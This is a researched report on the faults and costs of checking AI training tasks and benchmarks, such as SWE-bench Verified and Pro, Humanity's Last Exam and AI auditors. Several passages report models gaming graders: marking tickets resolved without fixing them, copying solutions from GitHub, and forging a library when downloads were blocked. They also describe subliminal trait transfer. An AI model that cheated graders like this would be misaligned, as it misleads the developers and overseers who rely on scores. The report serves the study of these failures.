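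These experiments show that cheating can cause wider misalignment, but not how often it does in commercial training. The researchers wanted their models to cheat and often told them how. They may also be less likely to publish experiments in which cheating had no wider effect.

### What buyers want checked

The people who buy and build RL tasks worry about many of the same faults. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". This remained the priority even though models had come to cheat less over the previous year. Some interviewees sell tasks and benefit from high standards. The article also doesn't measure how many purchased tasks are faulty.

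Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes two such faults in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (2026). In the first, a simulated sales system shows an agent old customer records. The agent makes a sensible decision based on the wrong information, loses reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In the second, a support agent earns reward for marking tickets "resolved" and learns to do so without solving the customer's problem.

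Auriel W advises fixing the environment before training further if more than 5% of attempts fail because of environment faults. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a much rarer fault can ruin training if the model learns to exploit it.

The blind solve described earlier is good at finding graders that reject right answers. If a second expert solves the task correctly and gets no reward, something is wrong with the grader or the instructions. But a blind solve is a poor test for loopholes, because the expert isn't looking for ways to get the reward without solving the task.

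Reading the model's attempts can reveal both faults, but it is slow. Auriel's earlier post *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* estimates about 90 minutes for ten attempts. At $90 an hour, reading all 64 attempts at one task would cost $864. At a 3% pass rate, about two attempts would succeed, and reading only those would cost $27. They would include any cheat that worked, but the reviewer should also sample a few failures to look for wrongly rejected answers. The post suggests asking whether a person could have solved the task with the same information.

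Test scores are a poor substitute for reading a model's outputs because they can miss cheating. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against judges with planted biases. When models learned to cheat, their biased scores kept rising while their unbiased scores levelled off or fell. Yet some of these models did almost as well as before on a general benchmark.

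The most direct way to find a loophole is to attack the grader, repair it and attack again. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which AI agents attacked 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 that they could cheat on, about 16%. Other agents repaired the tasks and tried to solve them, which matters because a stricter grader may start rejecting honest solutions. In a separate test that Gupta and Joshi describe, tightening the graders cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the rate of real success.

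A developer that can't afford to test every task for exploits could start with the riskiest ones. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few trial runs to predict when cheating will take over and which training prompts contribute most to it. Acting on its predictions delayed cheating in later runs.

Attacking the grader once may not be enough, because a stronger model can find loopholes that a weaker one missed. A lab that uses the same task in five training runs, as Mechanize assumed in its estimate of computing costs, may have to repeat the attacks before each run.

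## Who checks the tests that models are judged by?

A lab that trains on a faulty task wastes its own money, but the tests used to compare models are often public, and nobody in particular is responsible for checking them. The best-known example for coding agents is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and edits the code, and the grader runs tests that the model can't see. The project's programmers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, which may not be the only one that works.

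### Ten reviews for each problem kept

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the problems. One unfair test required a warning in exact wording that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining problems and called them SWE-bench Verified.

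The 5,097 reviews come to about ten for each problem kept. OpenAI doesn't say what they cost, but if each review took half an hour at $90 an hour, the total would be about $229,000, or $459 per problem kept. That is within the usual price range for a new RL task.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so unfair tests had made the model look less capable than it was.

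### Why 59.4% means at least 16%

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score at 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

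That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model kept failing. Models keep failing a problem if its tests reject correct work, so these problems were more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Some of those may have tests that are too weak, or unfair tests that o3 passed by guessing or remembering the missing detail.

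Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models check all 500 problems for tests that require something not stated in the task. Both models flagged 117 problems, or 23%. On problems whose status was known, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The missed faults and false flags roughly cancel out here, so 23% is a reasonable estimate for this type of fault, though the known cases were probably clearer than most.

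In one of OpenAI's examples, a bug report says that a function for solving equations misses a root. The programmers who fixed it also fixed two other bugs at the same time, and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the reported bug fails.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified the parameter as part of a later version of the software. Memory is especially useful on unfair problems like this, because the model can't work out the missing detail from the request.

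### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data vendor Scale AI. The next day, a volunteer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro problems. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because the programmers had given an "is not one of" filter the behaviour of "is one of". A commenter who audited the whole public set judged 15–24% of the problems unsolvable, reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

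OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, four and a half months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but this could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

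The best score on Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of those passes, and cheating may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied the solution from a project's history.

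OpenAI had a commercial reason to disown the benchmark. In Artificial Analysis's index, its coding agent had scored 31 points on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests. But Scale AI, which had the opposite interest, also found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI that repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but a smaller share gave wrong grades. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests.

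| Date | Check | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Three reviews of each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems | OpenAI | 500 kept as Verified |
| February 2026 | At least six reviews of each of 138 Verified problems | OpenAI | 82 faulty |
| February 2026 | Audit of 100 random Pro problems | A volunteer | Many tests too weak |
| July 2026 | Five reviews of each of 286 Pro problems | OpenAI | 249 broken |
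| October 2026 | Review of all 731 public Pro problems | Scale AI and Reflection AI | 391 repaired, 89 removed |

Whoever ran each check presumably paid for it, though the volunteer gave time rather than money. OpenAI's three rounds included at least 7,355 reviews. Scale AI's contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. At $90 an hour, that is about $36,000, or $182 per flagged task. The total is less than the price of two website replicas for training, but it leaves out staff time and computing.

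Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026), another audit of coding benchmarks, found that the prompts for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) leave requirements unclear.

### Faults in other tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, and then put it through two stages of review. Questions with wrong answer keys easily pass the first filter, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models can solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps a fifth of the sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones, which raises the faulty share to 21%.

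The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who then reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, later found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. Phan and colleagues then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disputed about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap between the two reviews comes from the counting rule.

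In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the published explanation, which doesn't count toward the score. Where the question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its score on the whole exam rose from 33% to 43%. All seven models in their results scored higher after the revisions, but their order stayed the same apart from one broken tie. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because language models helped to propose and check the revisions and may have moved some answers toward those that models already tended to give.

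Simpler tests seem to have fewer faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, cite a finding that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, contain errors. They also had an AI agent audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of them. People checked 56 of these reports and found 73% fully correct. If that holds for the rest, the rate of major faults is closer to 19%.

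Experts can miss a fault when each part of a task looks reasonable by itself. Nine experts had helped validate ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, but *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 faults that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. In one task, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who already know a solution stop noticing what the instructions leave out. Reviewers can also forget how a model's situation differs from their own. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a coding task that reviewers had marked as clear although key details were available only through web links, which models taking the test can't open.

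### Better models expose more faults

An unfair test makes little difference to a weak model, which would usually have failed anyway. Suppose that 16% of a benchmark's problems, spread evenly across levels of difficulty, reject every correct solution. A model that can really solve a share a of the problems scores 0.84a, and the share of its failures that are the benchmark's fault is

0.16a / (1 − 0.84a).

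| Problems the model can really solve | Its score | Share of its failures caused by faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 80% | 67% | 39% |
| 95% | 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 84% | 100% |

When OpenAI released Verified, GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%. In this example, the benchmark would cause fewer than one in ten failures at that score, so someone reading through them would mostly see real mistakes. At a score of 80.9%, the benchmark would cause about four in five failures.

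*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research from its code. Once agents scored close to the maximum, the researchers found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into the errors or the shortcuts.

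Dan and colleagues also had strong agents attempt every Pro task and examined the failures. This exposed 39 suspect tasks they had missed when comparing the instructions with the tests. In one task, no agent in their earlier runs had guessed that the grader required an application's name without its ".app" ending. After they added this to the instructions, all five systems they tried solved the task. Stronger agents also find new ways to cheat. When the researchers cut off internet access, some agents forged a software library they could not download.

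A benchmark therefore needs checking again as models improve. Nadgir and colleagues criticise the usual practice of replacing a benchmark with a harder one once models do well on it, mainly because developers then stop learning about other things, such as reliability and cost. The SWE-bench story suggests that the replacement also brings new faults that nobody has found yet.

### Everyone gains and one party pays

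Economists call something a public good if using it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A corrected public benchmark fits this description. Aggarwal and Hu used the results of 155 public submissions to Verified, and the teams behind those submissions could all benefit from OpenAI's reviews for free. Each lab would rather another lab paid, as with audits of public datasets.

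Correcting a public benchmark is also a poor investment because the benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. Once the questions and solutions are online, they can end up in training data. OpenAI stopped using Verified after 18 months. If the original reviews cost $229,000, that is about $12,700 per month of use. Developers can slow the decline by putting tests behind passwords and filtering them out of training data, but this depends on every developer cooperating.

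A private benchmark lasts longer than a public one, and its owner can charge for using it, so the owner has more reason to pay for checks. OpenAI says it will keep investing in privately written tests. But outsiders can't look for faults in a private test. The volunteer who warned about Pro could do so only because its questions were public.

A lab that pays for an audit may also look harder for faults that hurt its own scores. OpenAI's audit of Verified started from problems that o3 had failed, which works better for finding unfair tests than weak ones. Both kinds of fault are common. When Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the unfair tests they had found, the scores of the top 30 submissions rose by up to 12 percentage points. They also cite a study in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30.

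### From a faulty test to a model's behaviour

Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Faults in the tests can change both scores and rankings. In the study with stricter tests, all 30 submissions changed rank. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied published solutions from the website GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had added about 16 percentage points to its score, so a developer who looked only at the score would prefer this model to an equally capable one that didn't copy.

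None of these studies traces how such a choice affects the behaviour of a released model. The closest real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the problem there was a missing test for sycophancy rather than a faulty one.

Faulty test problems could also affect behaviour if developers trained models on them or on tasks built in the same way. Dan and colleagues note that training environments for coding agents use the same format as SWE-bench. Training on a task like the "edit_only" problem would reward only solutions that met the hidden requirement through memorisation or guesswork, and would discourage solutions that did only what the user asked.

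There is better evidence for an effect from training on faulty tasks than from choosing between versions. Zhu and Kang found that such training lowers accuracy, and Jose and Stastny found that it can increase misalignment. But Jose and Stastny broke their tests deliberately, and nobody has published a count of SWE-bench-style faults in the tasks that labs train on.

Safety decisions also depend on test scores. OpenAI built Verified partly to track whether its models had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Suppose a lab requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a benchmark. If the tests for 16% of the problems rejected correct solutions, a model that can solve 55% would score only 46%, and the lab would not apply the safeguards. Weak tests and leaked answers inflate scores, which could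 trigger safeguards too early.

OpenAI warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. Outsiders rely on the scores too. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it added Pro to its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions". The errors in the scores are well documented, but no published evidence shows that they changed a release decision. OpenAI used SWE-bench as only one of several measures of autonomy.

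SWE-bench measures capability, but faults in tests of honesty or harmful behaviour would distort the evidence about alignment, and those tests may be in worse condition. The audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues flagged major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, the highest rate of any category, compared with 14.1% for coding and 13.2% for maths. About half of the faults in safety tests were in the grading, which often relies on a language model's judgement. If 73% of the reports of major faults are correct, as in the hand-checked sample, about 31% of the safety tasks are seriously flawed. But that sample came from benchmarks that developers use to support claims about capability, and the auditor may be more or less accurate on safety tests. Having experts review 300 of the 1,646 flagged safety tasks would give a much better estimate and cost about $55,000, at $182 per task.

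## Can AI do the checking more cheaply?

Expert review costs $182 per task, several hundred times as much as a first pass by AI. Tu and colleagues had five leading models audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, or under 30 cents a task. The value of the cheaper check depends on what it establishes.

### What a pass means

Developers use four main kinds of automated check.

| Method | How it could check an answer to x² = 9 | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
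|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Scores the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives every root" | The judge thinks the reply meets the criteria | A bad rubric, or a reply that fools the judge |
| Critic model | Lists possible faults for a human reviewer | The reviewer accepted none of the faults on the list | Faults that the critic and the reviewer both overlook |
| Code execution | Runs a program that substitutes 3 and −3 into the equation | The answer works in the cases tested | Cases that nobody thought to test |
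| Formal proof checking | Checks every step of a proof that 3 and −3 are the only roots | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | A formal statement that differs from the question |

Proof checking gives the strongest guarantee, but someone has to translate the question into a formal language first. If the question asks for every root of an equation but the translation restricts x to positive numbers, the checker will correctly accept a proof that 3 is the only root, even if the equation also has a negative one.

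Running code to check it has a similar weakness when a model writes both the solutions and the tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) argues that the quality of these tests limits the quality of the training data. It cites a comparison in which filtering code with model-written tests was no better than not filtering it.

None of these methods shows where an item came from or whether a developer may lawfully use it.

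### Faults that people had missed

OpenAI tested an AI critic on the company's own training data in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which bugs were there. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review, which would cost $75 at $90 an hour.

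CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the item again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" items without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

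Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only items the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of the data, it exposed faults in 6% of all items, the same share as the second contractor, but with a quarter of the human reviews. Reading the critique may also have swayed the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether catching more faults produced a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

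More recent systems audit whole tasks, including the instructions, software and grader. Wang and colleagues compared their auditor's reports with repairs that maintainers had made independently to Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The auditor found 14 of the 21 faults the maintainers had repaired. On 50 tasks from the bioinformatics benchmark BixBench, it found 15 of the 24 faults that experts had corrected.

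Tu and colleagues' five models together found 20 of those 24, while their best single model found 13. Different models evidently overlook different faults, so it can help to collect reports from several. Taking a majority vote instead would discard a real fault that only one model had noticed.

### What falling prices change

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. At the average rate, a 30-cent audit would cost about 2 cents in a year.

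That calculation holds only if checking keeps requiring the same level of ability. Labs want harder tasks as their models improve, and checking those may take the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the most advanced models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. So checking the newest RL tasks may not be getting cheaper, even though checking school algebra is becoming almost free.

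Even so, 30 cents is very little compared with the cost of a missed fault. If 10% of tasks are faulty and each missed fault costs a lab $2,400, a 30-cent check on every task pays for itself if it catches one in every 800 faults. A lab therefore has reason to buy the check even without pressure from regulators or courts. A volunteer could also afford to start auditing a public benchmark, since a first pass over all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks would cost about $219 at the same price. But a low price gives a lab no reason to fix faults it profits from, such as labels that reward flattery.

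People still have to examine what an AI auditor reports. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 tasks are faulty and the auditor finds two thirds of them. If 73% of its reports are correct, as in Wang and colleagues' hand-checked sample, it flags about 92 tasks.

| Way of checking 1,000 tasks | Cost of AI | Cost of people at $182 per task reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every task | $0 | $182,000 | $182,000 |
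| AI audits every task, people review the flagged ones | $300 | $16,700 | $17,000 |
| The same, after AI prices fall 13-fold | $23 | $16,700 | $16,700 |

Using AI cuts the cost of checking by about 90%, but making the AI cheaper would save almost nothing more, because human labour makes up 98% of the remaining cost. More accurate reports would save more than cheaper ones. The human labour may also fall on someone else, as when an outsider spends a few dollars on AI reports and sends them unchecked to a benchmark's maintainers, who then have days of work to do. In the example costed here, the auditor also missed 33 faults.

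### When the checker makes the maker's mistakes

If one model writes an answer and another checks it, an error gets through only when both fail. If each fails on a share p of the items and their failures are independent, both fail on p² of them, or 1% when p is 10%.

The correlation ρ measures how far the real overlap exceeds that level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p − p²).

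The overlap can't be larger than p, because neither model fails more often than that. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The checker is still 90% accurate overall, but it now misses 64% of the maker's errors.

| Correlation between failures | Items on which both fail | Share of the maker's errors that the checker catches |
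|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 76% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |

The last three rows use the lowest, average and highest correlations between pairs of leading models reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). That paper is also the source of the earlier finding that nine judges are worth about two. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. At the average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6 independent votes.

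Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and by that standard the models got about a third of the items wrong. Their errors may overlap less on questions with clearer answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the *same* wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

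A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. If both models fail on 6.4% of items and agree on 60% of those, 3.8% of all items pass with a wrong answer.

Choosing a checker from another company helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one dataset and 7 on the other. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same mistake, and the more accurate models answer correctly most often.

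The researchers also used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated more accurate ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A lab that trains a new model with a weaker judge risks teaching it the judge's mistakes.

Running code and checking proofs avoid much of this problem, but it can return if the model that wrote the answer also chooses the test cases.

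### Training on model-written data

Errors that pass a check matter more when the next model learns from them. Repeated training on a model's own output can make successive models worse, a problem known as model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when filtering can prevent it. Suppose a share p of the generated labels is wrong, and the filter keeps a share φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. The right labels it keeps outnumber the wrong ones as long as

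p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

In an idealised problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, a model trained on the filtered labels gets every answer right if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a threshold, and every answer wrong if it is above. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. An independent checker that is right 90% of the time keeps 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, which raises the threshold to 90%. The checker with a correlation of 0.6 keeps 96% of right labels and 64% of wrong ones, which raises it only to 60%.

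Real datasets are finite, so the share of labels still wrong after checking also matters. If 10% of the labels start out wrong, the independent checker leaves 1.2% wrong and the correlated one leaves 6.9%.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea with a small model that estimates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. New models trained on up to 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. With a filter that let through about half of the wrong answers, the new models still matched the original.

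The original model could not have done this filtering itself. For 60% of problems, at least one of its 50 candidate answers was right, but the candidate it rated most likely was right for only 19%.

A model that writes better doesn't always check better, either. In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and models including Llama 2 itself selected some of them for training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Llama 2's selections worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. When the researchers selected the one-eighth of Llama 2's summaries that were closest to human-written ones, the resulting model beat one trained on the entire human-written dataset.

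These experiments covered one round of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds, mainly in a simple statistical model. Filtering helps at first because it removes random errors. In the long run, the trained model converges on the answers the verifier treats as correct, so its remaining error equals the verifier's bias. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. For example, if the verifier accepts the claim that x² = 9 has one root, repeated filtering will eventually produce a model that makes the same mistake.

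They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer when the output was filtered and degraded badly when it wasn't. Both studies used small models, so they are better evidence of how filtering works than of how much a large developer would gain from it.

### Traits that a content check cannot see

Data can also change a model's behaviour even when every item is harmless and correct. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to cats, then fine-tune a "student", which is the same model without the instruction, on what is left. In the 2026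 paper's replication, the student trained on 10,000 examples and then answered 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Students trained only on the numbers sometimes pick up the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with program code and written reasoning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that, in their number experiments, a filter had already removed 23–38% of the data for breaking formatting rules. Paying an expert to spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 remaining examples would cost $150,000, and the expert would probably find nothing wrong.

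The effect is far from universal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found the effect brittle.

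The effect also occurs with ordinary text, not only numbers and code. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of ordinary text. Two AI judges and a keyword filter screened the paraphrases, but two of five animal preferences still transferred strongly. The researchers tested no safety-relevant traits and could not completely rule out subtle differences in meaning.

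A judge model can also pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that a judge's hidden preference can reach a student model through scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

Knowing which model produced or scored the data may therefore reveal a risk that reading the data does not. Producing or scoring the data with a different model from the one being trained seems to reduce this risk, and it also slightly reduces shared errors. But a developer can do this only if the provenance records are accurate, and contractors make them inaccurate when they secretly use a language model.

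Other defences are less certain. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training items, and found them unreliable for this purpose. Monitoring internal features, like the toxic persona feature described earlier, might warn developers who know which features to watch. Asking the finished model 50 questions is cheap, but someone must first guess which trait to test for.

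### Checking the checker

A developer can measure a checker's detection rate by planting known faults, as OpenAI's contractors did. If the checker finds 55 of 100, its true rate for that kind of fault is probably between 45% and 65%. Planted faults can be misleading, however. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs people inserted were harder to spot and more severe on average than those people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Planted faults also include only the kinds that somebody thought of.

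Experts have to examine items that the checker passed to find out what it misses in real data. Using another AI model would be cheaper, but it may miss the same errors. The three AI arbitrators in the preference-label audit also all agreed on only a fifth of the errors that one of them had confirmed. Having experts independently solve a random 300 of the passed items at $45 each would cost $13,500. If they found no errors, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate among passed items is below about 1%. The developer needs a new sample whenever the checker or the type of data changes substantially.

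Statistical methods can reduce this cost by combining a few expert answers with many AI judgements. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of expert answers needed by more than half. A lab that would need 300 expert answers to evaluate its newest model would still need at least 150, at a cost of $6,750, even if the AI judge were free.

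## What does the law require, and whom does it make pay?

A lab may pay for expert checks it would rather skip if a law requires them or if skipping them could cost it money in court. As of December 2026, most rules on training data concern where the data came from and whether the developer may use it. Few concern whether the data is correct, and the EU's main rule on errors does not apply yet.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What someone has to establish | Who pays first |
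|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies from December 2027 | Correctness, origin and suitability | Companies that build high-risk systems |
| China's generative AI measures and standards | In force | Lawful sources, little banned content, accurate labels | Companies that offer AI services to the public |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force | What the data consists of, for a public summary | Developers of general-purpose models |
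| California's AB 2013 | In force, under challenge in court | Sources, licensing and cleaning, for a public summary | Developers of generative AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Nothing in advance, but defects that injure people lead to compensation | Manufacturers, including software companies |
| US copyright law | In force | A lawful copy and a lawful use | Developers |
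| White House accord | Voluntary | That companies' controls on their models work | The six companies that signed |

### Rules about errors

Software that marks school exams is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so Article 10 will require its developer to use data that is error-free "to the best extent possible". A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu extends this requirement to labels. If an answer key gives 3 but not −3 as a solution to x² = 9, the omission is an error that the developer should try to find.

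The Act leaves unclear how much checking a developer must do, because it sets no maximum error rate and no minimum sample. Read literally, Article 10 would require a developer to keep checking for as long as another check might find an error. Article 8 softens this by tying the requirements to the state of the art. A company that pays an expert $15 to read each answer and one that pays $45 for an independent solution could both argue that they comply. The European Commission's short summary of Article 10 leaves out the qualification "to the best extent possible" and calls for data "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force.

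The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. French pupils write one half as 0,5, so a training set of only American answers might not meet this requirement for exam-marking software used in France, even if every label were correct. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights.

Nobody has to meet these requirements yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as exam marking. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI set these dates. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

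Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so such standards would settle much of the doubt about what "best extent possible" means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

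When Article 10 does apply, the company that has to pay for checking the data may be unable to check it. Suppose a small firm builds its exam-marking software on a large developer's language model. The firm can check its own 6,000 marked answers, but it can't inspect trillions of tokens of pretraining text that it has never seen. The Act requires the large developer to tell such customers what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it was selected, but not to certify that the data is correct. It is unclear how far Article 10 applies to a general-purpose model's pretraining data.

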